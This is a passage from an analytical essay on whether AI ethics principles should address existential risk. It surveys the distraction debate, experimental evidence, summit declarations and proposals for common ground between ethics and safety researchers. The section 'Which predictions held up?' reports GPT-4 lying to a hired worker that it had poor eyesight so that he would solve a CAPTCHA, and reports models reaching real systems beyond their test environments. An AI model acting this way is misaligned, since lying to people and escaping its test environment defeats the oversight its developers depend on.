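Finally, some critics feared that talk of existential risk would distract from present harm. In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Meredith Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the debate, and draws companies' and politicians' attention to future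 systems, so present harm gets neglected. They reply that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that more money could pay for work on both kinds of risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer, but the reply about ChatGPT is sound.

### The case for including them

*Big bang, low bar*, a response to the Nature editorial, relies on the ordinary risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before one can safely ignore it. A nuclear reactor warrants a containment building even if it probably won't melt down. The rule doesn't determine how much to spend, and it needs a minimum probability, because otherwise every imaginable disaster would warrant a clause in a list of principles.

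Häggström tries to show that this risk is above any sensible limit. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, he says, so it would be strange if nothing better were possible. AI might reach that level fairly soon, and unless its makers align it, it may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. He admits that none of this is proof and that he mostly sympathizes with the safety side. He is least convincing when he speculates about the psychology of ethicists who disagree with him.

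Supporters of inclusion also argued that rules and research take time. People usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, but this may not work for a system that resists correction. Six of the speakers analysed in *Why They Disagree* (2025) similarly argued that people respond only to immediate crises, and that by the time one came it would be too late to act.

The last argument is that present and future problems share causes. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued for bridging near-term and long-term concerns in 2019, while many of the lists were still being written. A developer who can't explain a model's decision to refuse a loan can't explain a more capable model's plans either. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that existing systems could also worsen dangers from other sources, without any superintelligence. Loi and colleagues themselves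 describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, a weakened democracy fails to coordinate with others, and the world then can't deal with existential threats. They use it to criticise longtermists for neglecting rights, but it is equally a reason to put rights and catastrophic risk in the same document.

### Which predictions held up?

The evidence goes against the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. Häggström cites two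 earlier studies with similar results. Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on ethical problems. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew during 2023, when AI extinction risk was constantly in the news, though much else changed that year.

However, these experiments tested the effect of headlines in a survey, not years of lobbying, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The summits give mixed evidence. In Paris, jobs, energy and access to AI replaced catastrophic risk, which looks like competition for attention. But the New Delhi declaration left out catastrophic risk and even the weak sense of human control, so governments that lose interest in one danger don't necessarily turn to the others.

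The prediction about companies was partly right. They seem comfortable with the subject of catastrophic harm as long as it imposes no duties on them. The heads of leading laboratories signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building AI, and the White House Accord lets companies set their own standards. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a binding law on catastrophic harm.

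The belief that loss of control was too speculative for policy has held up worst. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker it had hired online that it was a person with poor eyesight, so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. By 2026, several companies' models had reached real systems outside their test environments. These cases are far from a takeover and do not establish how likely one is, but drafters could no longer dismiss the problem as science fiction.

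It is less clear that early principles would have helped. In 2016 the IEEE's committee on AGI recommended that institutions decide in advance what would trigger a special safety review, seven years before Anthropic published a policy of that kind, which suggests that useful preparation was possible. But California endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles in 2018 and passed no binding law on catastrophic risk until 2025. Once governments took an interest, they wrote a declaration within a year of ChatGPT's release. Tests, auditors and standards take much longer, and governments are still working on them. A sentence in a 2019 list would have advanced that work only if somebody had funded it.

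### Was it a reasonable choice in 2018?

Drafters in 2018 did not have this evidence. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which Häggström considers the most ambitious forecast of its time, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, with a very wide spread. A hospital writing rules for diagnostic software could reasonably leave transformative AI to others, and so could Microsoft if its principles were meant for people building office products.

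The omission is harder to defend in a list for a whole society. Thirty years is within the working life of a power station, and the estimates varied so widely that the date could come much sooner. A clause could be as modest as the one in the EU experts' draft, which asked mainly for monitoring and research, and it would take nothing away from fairness or privacy. The best argument against including one was that ministers who read about self-improving machines might have taken the rest of the list less seriously. That was a sensible worry in 2018, but it was a reason to word the clause carefully rather than omit it.

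Avoiding speculation was never a good reason to omit the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety. The principle applies to delivery robots as much as to AGI, so even a drafter who thought superintelligence impossible could have adopted it without contradiction.

### Proposals for common ground

Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that the two communities seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from legal theory for a policy that people support for different reasons. Loi and colleagues doubt that genuine dialogue is possible while longtermists use methods that let extinction outweigh everything else. But the two communities could reach this type of agreement by accepting the same rule, without ranking the risks.

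Häggström would like ethicists and safety researchers to unite against those who want AI companies to race ahead without restrictions. He quotes Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote up the Asilomar conference, who argues that the leading companies do not know how to control their AIs, so neither the people who want less racist AI nor those who fear being killed by it will get what they want. Such an alliance may not last, and Häggström reports that Torres regards safety researchers as future allies of the people the alliance would oppose.

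*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, including work on bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many safety researchers and organisations don't describe their field that way. A broad definition could make cooperation easier, but it could also obscure particular ideas, as the broad category "do no harm" did.

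Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer to start with shared problems. They warn against "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each community states its priorities and nobody asks how they interact. Lists of principles are prone to this because a drafter can satisfy both sides with a clause on fairness and a clause on control. Roytburg and Miller suggest a single benchmark on which a model must both resist attempts to break its safeguards and treat different groups fairly. A model that refused every request from one group would fail the fairness part even if it passed the safeguards part.

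Both sides of the split have already used one clause, the termination obligation. Privacy advocates wrote it in 2018 without having to predict superintelligence, and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, who do worry about superintelligence, borrowed it in 2025.
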